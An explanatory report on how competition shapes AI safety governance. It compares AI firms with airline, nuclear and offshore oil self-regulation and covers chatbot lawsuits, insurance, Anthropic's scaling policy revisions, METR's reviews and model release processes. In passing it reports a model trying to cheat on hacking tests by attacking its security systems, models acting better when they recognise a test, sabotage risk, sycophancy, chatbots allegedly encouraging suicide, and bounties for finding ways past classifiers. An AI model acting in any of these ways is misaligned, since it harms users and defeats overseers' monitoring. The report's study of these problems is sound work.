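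In a later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, however, Madsen, a researcher at BYU, found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Airlines close to their profit targets had more accidents, perhaps because a small saving could determine whether they met them.

### What a crash costs the airline

In *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, Mitchell and Maloney (1989) measured how investors reacted to 56 crashes between 1964 and 1987. By Rose's account, the airline's shares fell by about 2.3% in the two days after a crash that involved pilot error, a loss of $31 million in 1990 dollars. Higher insurance premiums explained about a third of the loss. Shares fell about half as much when the airline was not at fault. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors punish only airlines that are to blame, but Rose points out that the difference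 between the two groups could be due to chance.

A loss of $31 million is a weak deterrent. An airline that cut its yearly chance of such a crash by one percentage point would save its shareholders about $310,000 a year on average. If a crash kills 100 people, the same improvement saves one life a year. But Rose warns against inferring too much from small losses, because passengers know that flying carries some risk and may learn little about an airline from a single crash.

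Competition may have strengthened the penalty. Another study that Rose reviews found that before deregulation, crashes had almost no effect on an airline's bookings. After deregulation, an airline that had a crash lost perhaps 10% to 15% of one month's traffic, which makes sense if passengers had more alternatives. But this estimate comes from only 13 crashes and is very imprecise.

A regulator can cause a company larger losses than passengers do. When a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979 and killed 273 people, McDonnell Douglas lost about 10% of its market value in four days. It lost roughly another 10% when the FAA grounded all DC-10s. A study of 18 routes found no lasting tendency among passengers to avoid the aircraft. Cruise likewise lost far more from its permit suspension than from its fines.

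### Nuclear operators as each other's inspectors

Klein and Leffler note that if buyers can't tell firms apart, one firm's poor quality reduces sales for all of them. Nuclear power had an extreme version of this problem. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped issuing operating licences for most of a year, and companies that had nothing to do with the accident faced new rules and public hostility.

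Reactor owners also partly insured each other. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damages from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance, every reactor owner has to contribute. Devanney, a blogger with a low opinion of the NRC, calls this a "suicide pact" and credits it with the industry's quick response. He probably overstates its importance, because in 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for each accident (the limit is now about $158 million). The threat that regulators or voters would close everyone's plants was much larger.

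The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* includes INPO's own description of how it works. Every company licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States is a member. Teams of INPO staff and engineers from other companies' plants visit each site and compare it with standards that often exceed the legal requirements. INPO expected to borrow about 650 of these engineers for short assignments in 2025.

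INPO gives each plant a written report and a numerical grade. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes two-week visits every two years and an annual closed meeting where chief executives see their companies ranked from best to worst. The grades also affect insurance rates, and members let INPO send its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an industry-owned insurer. If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO can complain to the company's board and eventually suspend its membership. The NRC has powers that INPO lacks, such as closing a plant, and INPO makes sure that the NRC hears about violations the company doesn't report.

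INPO keeps the reports confidential so that plant workers will speak frankly. That confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to judge INPO, which supplies many of the industry's performance figures. Plants now run at a median of over 93% of capacity, and industrial accidents and workers' radiation doses are near record lows. But these results aren't all due to INPO, because the NRC also became stricter after 1979 and a plant earns more money when it avoids breakdowns.

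Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much INPO needed the regulator. In December 1984 INPO found "clear evidence of declining performance" there, according to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* compiled by TMIA, a local watchdog group. The next year, an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. INPO did not manage to stop the decline, and in March 1987 the NRC shut the plant because operators were still sleeping on duty.

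### Could direct competitors do the same?

Most nuclear operators in 1979 were local monopolies whose prices the states controlled, so they lost no customers by helping a plant in another state. Some operators now compete to sell electricity, and INPO forbids members to use its information for competitive advantage. Reliabilityweb describes an engineer from Exelon who spent a week helping a plant owned by Entergy, a competitor, with his managers' full support. Airlines compete much more directly, yet many pool confidential safety reports in a programme with the FAA, so rivalry alone evidently doesn't prevent cooperation on safety.

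The offshore oil industry was less successful. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling criticised the American Petroleum Institute for being both the industry's main lobbyist and the author of its safety standards. An industry representative said these standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could already meet. The government had copied many of them into its rules. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in US waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places.

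The commission's co-chair, William Reilly, wanted a body like INPO with strong government backing (Insurance Journal, *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety*, 2010). The industry created a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but put it inside the same lobbying organisation. INPO, by contrast, does not lobby for nuclear power.

AI companies share some of the nuclear industry's problem, because a disaster with one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them. But an engineer visiting from a rival lab could learn how to build a better model as well as a safer one, whereas a visiting nuclear engineer learns little that would help win another plant's customers. A permanent staff of inspectors who don't work for rivals would reduce the risk of leaking commercially useful knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded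 in 2023, shares safety information among its members, but the founders did not set it up to inspect or grade one another.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

Growing numbers of people who say a chatbot harmed them or their relatives have been suing AI companies. In June 2026, *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026) described a parent's claim that ChatGPT did too little to prevent a child's suicide. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against the company, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Other suits concern medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes parents who allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for their daughter to cut back on the medicine that was keeping her alive.

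These are allegations, but liability law is relatively well suited to the kind of harm they describe. The victim is identifiable, the injury comes soon after the conversation, and a chat log can show the product's exact replies. The plaintiff still has to prove that the chatbot caused the death, which is difficult if the person was already ill or suicidal.

Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In an important early ruling in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated Character.AI's app as a product for claims about defects in its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

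The law is less clear about what AI companies owe people who never used their products. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. If courts accept that argument, companies will have less reason to prevent harm to outsiders, and customers may not pay for that protection either.

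The suits seem to have influenced safeguards, judging by the timing. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued it over his suicide. Character.AI stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. But legislators and regulators were pressing both companies during the same months, so the suits may not have been the main cause.

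A 2024 EU directive makes it easier to sue over harm caused by software, including AI. It requires member states to apply strict liability to software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026, so an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect. This helps when harm is hard to trace, but not when the damage is more than the company can pay for.

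### Insurers and investors

Insurers could inspect AI companies and charge the careless ones more, as the nuclear industry's insurer can. Some have chosen to avoid the risk instead. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, published optional clauses that exclude injuries and damage caused by generative AI from general business cover, for use from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professionals.

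A company whose insurance excludes certain accidents has to pay for them itself, so it has more reason to prevent them, provided it could afford to pay. But the insurer then has no reason to check whether the company is preventing those accidents, and victims may get nothing if the company goes bankrupt.

Other insurers have offered new cover with narrow terms. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies through Lloyd's of London that pay if an AI tool performs worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it. A chatbot that was equally unreliable from the start would not qualify. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one source put the figure much lower. The company was also considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims. Cover of $300 million could settle many individual suits but would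 pay for only 6% of a $5 billion disaster.

Investors bear the losses that insurers don't, up to the value of their shares. Public companies in the US have to describe their main risks. Microsoft warned in 2018 that flawed AI could lead to legal liability and damage its reputation, and Alphabet issued a similar warning early in 2019. Such general warnings don't help investors work out which company is safer. They also make it harder for shareholders who lose money after an accident to claim in court that the company hid the risk.

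## The safety thresholds AI companies write for themselves

Lawsuits do little to deter companies from risking a catastrophe too large for any of them to pay for, such as an epidemic that someone started with an AI model's help. AI companies themselves wrote the most detailed rules for preventing such catastrophes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these safety frameworks in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework.

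### How a framework works

A company's safety framework starts with a capability threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

The company then has to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold. For example, it can ask the model hard questions about laboratory work, or compare how far novices get with and without the model's help. Anthropic's first policy specified some tests in advance. Anthropic dropped this approach in October 2024 because its best tests changed too often, and instead required its staff to argue that a model was far enough below the threshold.

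A model above the threshold needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic calls its safeguards against the misuse of models for biological and chemical weapons ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Separate AI models called classifiers block dangerous requests and answers, though vetted users can get exemptions. Outsiders can earn bounties for finding ways around the classifiers. Security measures make it harder to steal the model's weights, the files that contain the trained model.

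At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company may go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to have no financial stake in the company. The company needs approval from both only if its argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

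The same two executives propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. This power to amend is the biggest difference from the other industries. Boeing needed an act of Congress to escape the deadline for modern cockpit alerts, whereas Anthropic can change its own policy with a board vote. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and list the changes, so outsiders can at least see how the written standard has changed.

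### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic's 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, defended such policies that October in the essay "RSPs are pauses done right". Later versions kept the basic rule. Under the policy's earlier text, Anthropic could release a model only if it was far enough below the thresholds or already had the required safeguards, though interim measures could stand in for missing safeguards.

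The promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. A footnote in the October 2024 version contained a much broader exception. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

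Anthropic also made several smaller changes. After the policy's first year, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability (Anthropic, 2026). The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter one had led to rushed work. That reason is sensible, but a regulator would not usually let a company that was late with its tests choose a longer deadline.

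In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, including employees with unusual access or skill. Eight days later it applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. The timing suggests that Anthropic adjusted the standard to what it could meet by the launch. Anthropic said it made the change because the main biological danger came from many users getting past the safeguards, and because few employees could steal a model. It didn't cite competitors, so the change is only weak evidence that competition lowered the bar.

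### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic explicitly cited competition as a reason for rewriting its safety policy on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plan keeps the existing protections, but many of the stronger measures it once required of itself at higher thresholds are now recommendations. Anthropic has since amended the policy four times, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

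| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Protections against biological and chemical misuse | ASL-3 safeguards required | Anthropic will maintain or improve them |
| Security against the most capable states | Stronger standards required at higher thresholds | Recommended for the industry; Anthropic will fund ambitious security research |
| Pausing | Required if safeguards are not ready | Required only in certain competitive situations |
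| Models that automate AI research | Anthropic must make an "affirmative case" that it has mitigated the risks of misaligned goals | Industry should make a strong argument for safety; Anthropic will assess and report on its models |
| Public reporting | Key information about each assessment | A risk report every three to six months, plus a roadmap of safety goals |
| Outside review | Input from experts | Full review when a report covers a model above the automated research threshold and is heavily redacted |

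Anthropic might soon have had to make an affirmative case under its old policy. Version 2.2 required one for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the policy was rewritten, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach this threshold but acknowledged that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a sabotage risk report on the model anyway. The new policy has no separate threshold for entry-level work, although the risk reports it requires must cover models that might sabotage the company's research.

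Anthropic explains the rewrite by arguing that if one developer paused while the rest continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Companies seldom state so clearly that rivals are a reason to require less of themselves. Anthropic had little to gain by inventing this reason, though the difficulty of meeting the old requirements was probably another, unstated motive.

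The new policy lowered the bar mainly on paper. Anthropic says it had not yet had to pause while others went ahead, so there is no known model that the old policy would have stopped but the new one allowed.

The protections that Anthropic kept did not always work as described either. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. For those 11 months the bar was lower than most readers of the policy would have assumed, although contractors are easier to identify than the general public and the older policy allowed different safeguards for trusted users. People outside the company learned of the gap from a kind of report that did not exist before version 3.0.

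### When Anthropic still has to wait

An appendix to the policy lists three situations in which what Anthropic must do depends on its competitors. Two of them can require a delay, and both concern "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This requirement ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

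In the remaining case, a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match it, but does not have to delay anything in the meantime.

| Anthropic's position with a highly capable model | Does the appendix require delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor is close | Yes, until risk is contained or the lead is gone |
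| Strong evidence that all close competitors are safe | Yes, until Anthropic matches them |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No |
| Competitors' progress or safeguards are unknown | Not automatically; Anthropic uses its judgment |

The appendix therefore requires nothing in a close race against a careless competitor, the case that worries people most. Anthropic can still pause in any of these cases, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

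A promise to match safe competitors can also leave every company waiting for another to improve first. Suppose two companies make this promise before either has good safeguards. Neither has evidence that the other is safe, so neither has to improve. The promise could help preserve high standards once all the leading companies meet them, but something else has to get them to meet those standards in the first place.

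### Competitor clauses at other companies

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

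The last condition limits how far a race to the bottom can go. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 60%. OpenAI might weaken its safeguards to 65%, but not to 55%. If every other company had the same condition, the least careful company would set the minimum for all of them, and they could all fall to just above 60%.

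OpenAI's clause keeps its usual requirements in force if the company can't tell what a rival has done, whereas Anthropic's appendix doesn't automatically require a delay in that situation. But OpenAI's clause lets it lower existing safeguards, while Anthropic promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do.

Google DeepMind revised its framework in February 2025 to describe some protections as recommendations for the industry, since they would do little good unless all the relevant developers adopted them. Whether Google DeepMind adopts them may depend on whether others do. This reasoning resembles Anthropic's later reasoning, but the framework does not set conditions as specific as OpenAI's.

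Some frameworks require less from the start. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, the company would stop developing a model only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta couldn't reduce the risk. Help that was also available elsewhere would not count, so the threshold depended partly on what competitors offered.

xAI's framework of August 2025 set numerical limits that were easier to check but not demanding. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology, for instance. On a test of whether a model lies under pressure, the limit was a dishonesty rate of 50%.

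### OpenAI's "Critical" level

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI rated the risk from each model as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after applying safeguards. The company could release a model only if the risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and had to stop developing it if that risk was critical.

The 2025 version kept only the High and Critical levels and applied them to a model's capabilities. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability needs them during development too. OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards the Critical level required, so it promised to halt further development of such a model until it had. But OpenAI decides when the safeguards it has specified are good enough, and the competitor clause covers Critical capabilities as well as High ones.

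OpenAI set a very high Critical threshold for AI that improves AI. A model reaches it by performing as a superhuman research scientist, or by speeding up progress so much that, for several months in a row, a model generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold by doubling the pace of progress. Although the two companies measure progress differently, Anthropic could cross its threshold while OpenAI, moving just as fast, remained well below its own.

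### The case for conditional promises

A company that pauses alone may fall behind its competitors without making anyone safer. In the testing game, a thorough firm earned nothing against a quick one. Anthropic adds that a careful developer that fell behind could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models or influence everyone else.

This argument depends on whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces risk more than its participation in the race increases it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the whole field, but argues that Anthropic leads other companies to act more responsibly, partly by competing for staff. He asks recruits who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

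Competition could plausibly raise safety bars this way, but Amodei gives no figures for it and has an obvious interest in believing it. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 fits his account, though governments were also asking for them. Companies may also have copied each other's exceptions. Anthropic's footnote about competitors appeared in October 2024, Google DeepMind's wording in February 2025 and OpenAI's clause in April 2025.

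The case for relaxing a commitment is also stronger for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only one model that will give them, so if a competitor's model already does, a second one adds little danger. But a model that might escape its developer's control adds danger regardless of what other companies do. If six companies each run a model with an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 11%, even though each company can truthfully say it added only about 2 percentage points.

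Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who helped to develop version 3.0 and is married to the company's president, defended it on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Among other concerns, he argued that rigid rules distort judgment, because a company that must stop as soon as it admits a danger has a reason not to admit it, and would be freer to describe the danger honestly if it could continue. Anthropic's difficulty in deciding whether Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher shows how much could depend on such a judgment.

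Modest goals may also be more likely to lead to action. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal to build an internal system that could find ways past the company's biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and finished on 6 October 2026. The company chose the goal and judged its own success, but it had rated its confidence as only moderate, so the target was not trivial.

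### The case against them

Advance commitments are meant to restrain a company when it is tempted to act otherwise. Critics on LessWrong objected that Anthropic had given up its promise just as the promise was about to matter. Employees, policymakers and others had taken the earlier policy seriously, in part because Anthropic's staff described it as a way to bring about a pause. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI companies closely, argued that the change gave people less reason to rely on Anthropic's future promises.

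Mowshowitz (2026) returned to the point in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, written as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. He took the filing to mean that the company would admit outside evaluators but slow down only if the rest of the industry did. He also noted that the founders and employees together could overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which weakens one of the few checks on the executives who run the policy.

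Chris Painter, policy director at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had seen a draft of version 3.0. He told *Time* that Anthropic was moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He welcomed the greater transparency but worried that, without clear thresholds that force a decision, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. GovAI also saw value in the new reporting but was concerned about the loss of firm commitments.

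Better reporting makes up for weaker commitments only if the reports are reliable. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first risk report, from February. It agreed with the conclusion about the level of risk but found that the report's evidence did not adequately support it.

The strongest argument for the old policy is that a firm rule can change what a company does before the rule applies. Anthropic says its policy worked well as a "forcing function", meaning that a looming deadline made several teams do difficult work they might have put off. If staff know that a missed target will no longer delay a launch, some of that pressure disappears. But a rule that everyone expects the company to abandon doesn't create much pressure either.

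### How fast is twice as fast?

The first serious test of the new policy came within a year and concerned the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic treats this threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also treats the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

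Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. The policy gives an example in which a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods each year, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain. To achieve that in one year while still only tripling its computing power, the company would have to make its methods 27 times as efficient, an improvement that would normally take three years.

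The researchers would have to work even faster, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model to estimate that AI would have to multiply their labour by about four to nine to double overall progress at first, and perhaps by ten to sustain it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, considers the estimate very uncertain, though Anthropic's staff informally reported a boost of about 12 times.

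Anthropic kept changing the definition of the threshold. In April 2026 it clarified that the threshold referred to progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that a steady or slowing pace of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The July addition made the threshold harder to cross in one respect, but the reasoning is fair because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement.

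### The August report and METR's reviews

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though the company also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

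METR, which read the private version, agreed in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR used the risk report's own figures to calculate that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

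Knowing that the estimate is 1.97 gives a reader a very different understanding of the situation than knowing only that it is less than 2. The case resembles those of Boeing and Cruise, which left something important out of what they told regulators. The large difference is that Anthropic gave METR the missing figures and let it publish its criticism.

On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presented more recent evidence. It put the pace of improvement at roughly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025 and attributed most of the increase to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. With an estimate this rough, a company whose threshold is exactly two times has a lot of freedom to decide whether it has crossed it.

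Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could "accelerate other AI developers". Competition therefore limited what the public could check. Anthropic's reason is also partly about safety, since helping rivals speed up could make the race more dangerous.

METR had become more independent in the meantime. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a more limited October review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and reported that the company had removed nothing and that they had not changed any conclusions. In November, METR could also disclose whether redactions affected its findings. Anthropic still picks its reviewers, as the factories in Gujarat did before the reform, but its policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest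 in the company and requires the trust to approve its choice.

Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not used this power for the August report. The criticism came from a reviewer that Anthropic had chosen to let in.

### Anthropic crosses its threshold

In a share filing on 2 November, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic already had. On 9 November, Anthropic published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, finding with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold by itself. The next day, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

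Counting expected acceleration makes the threshold stricter, because faster progress shows up in test results only after the research that caused it is over. But it also makes the decision hard to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them, and that its forecasts were among the material it had redacted from METR's assessment.

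Version 2.2 would probably have required much more at this point. It had a threshold for models that could cause a similarly dramatic acceleration, above which Anthropic needed security designed to withstand attacks by states. Without that security, the company would have had to pause, use the exception in the policy's footnote or change the policy. However, Anthropic could have argued that the old rule applied to what a particular model could do, not to forecasts.

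Version 3.4 lists what Anthropic plans to do when the threshold is crossed, and none of it requires the company to stop. Anthropic intends to record all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or the models themselves. It also plans systematic tests of its models' goals and ambitious security research, some of which had begun months earlier.

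The rules on delay and outside review may not apply yet either, because they depend on a "highly capable" model and Anthropic had not put Mythos 5.2 in that category. The appendix does cover models that the company will develop imminently. But Anthropic would have to wait only if it had clear evidence that it was well ahead, or strong evidence that its close competitors were safe. Both are hard to get about companies that keep their best models and most of their data secret.

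Anthropic nevertheless took two steps on its own. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. The wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This went further than Mowshowitz had expected from the share filing a month earlier.

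The steps are small, however. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the 14 days his company adopted. If Anthropic trained a new frontier model every three months, the 14-day wait would take up about 15% of that time, and researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. Häggström (2026), a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop, calls the offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerously powerful AI. Waiting 14 days each time would then add 12 weeks.

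The gap between 14 days and 60 is roughly what one would expect if competition limits how much caution a company will accept on its own, though Anthropic describes the 14-day wait as an experiment and a first step. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current when it last updated its policy page on 2 December, so it had not yet written the waiting period into its policy.

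## How AI companies decide whether to release a model

Anthropic's 14-day wait limits how the company uses a new model internally. The company also runs tests and reviews before releasing the model to customers. Safety frameworks require some of these but mostly let the company decide how long they take and which results are good enough.

### From finished training to launch

Employees usually get a new model before the public does. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tightened the rules for this internal use of Astra, its most capable line of models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a new Astra model must pass alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developers intend, before staff can use it. The company then restricts its use for a period before making it widely available for coding. If the model misbehaves, monitoring software alerts people who can stop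 the task. Internal use exposes faults that short tests miss, but it also gives a poorly understood model access to the company's systems.

Other teams measure dangerous capabilities to find out which thresholds the model has crossed. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. So, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and experts tried the model against well-protected software. A company could easily skip this kind of follow-up when a launch is near.

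Behaviour tests measure what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. In one test, OpenAI gave models hacking exercises that were extremely hard or impossible, and left them a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to cheat 56% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra's behaviour triggered about half as many serious warnings as Sol's.

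Rare behaviour takes a lot of testing to find. If a model oversteps its instructions once in 1,000 tasks, testers need about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. With 54,000 tasks, they have the same chance of catching something that happens once in 18,000. But a model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test, and more tests of the same kind don't solve that problem.

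Outside testers include government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as METR, and commercial security firms. They depend on the AI company for access and usually join late, when the model is nearly finished.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Senior executives decide, and a board committee can overrule them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide. At both companies, people who are also responsible for the business therefore hold or share the final say. The last step is to publish a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards.

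When the launch date is fixed, delays mostly cut into the later steps. If a company plans six weeks of training followed by four weeks of testing, and training takes three weeks longer than expected, testers have one week left. Outside testers may then get an early version that differs from the one customers will use, and executives may see the results only after marketing has begun.

A system card can also be incomplete or wrong at launch. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the day it launched the model. Six days later it added that the absence of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in all settings. On 22 September it corrected some health scores because staff had set up the test wrongly. Neither change would probably have stopped the launch, and a company that corrects its report is more trustworthy than one that doesn't. But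 early customers did not have the important warning that OpenAI added on 9 September.

### Rushed tests in 2025

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the process. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, which the company was about to launch. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. The sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. This was probably true of some tests, but automation would not have helped with faults that take people weeks to notice.

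Later that month OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but other tests and early users' reactions looked good, so OpenAI went ahead. Afterwards it promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch.

Some companies also published safety documentation late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety document about three weeks later. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a card for it in August. Outsiders can't check a company's safety tests without this documentation, though its absence doesn't prove that the company skipped them.

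Competition affected release timing at the end of 2025. After Google launched Gemini 3 in November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red", and the company released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. This time OpenAI published a system card on launch day, *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, which describes the safeguards as largely the same as those for the two previous versions. Reusing safeguards is reasonable for a small update, but riskier if the new model can do something dangerous that the old one couldn't.

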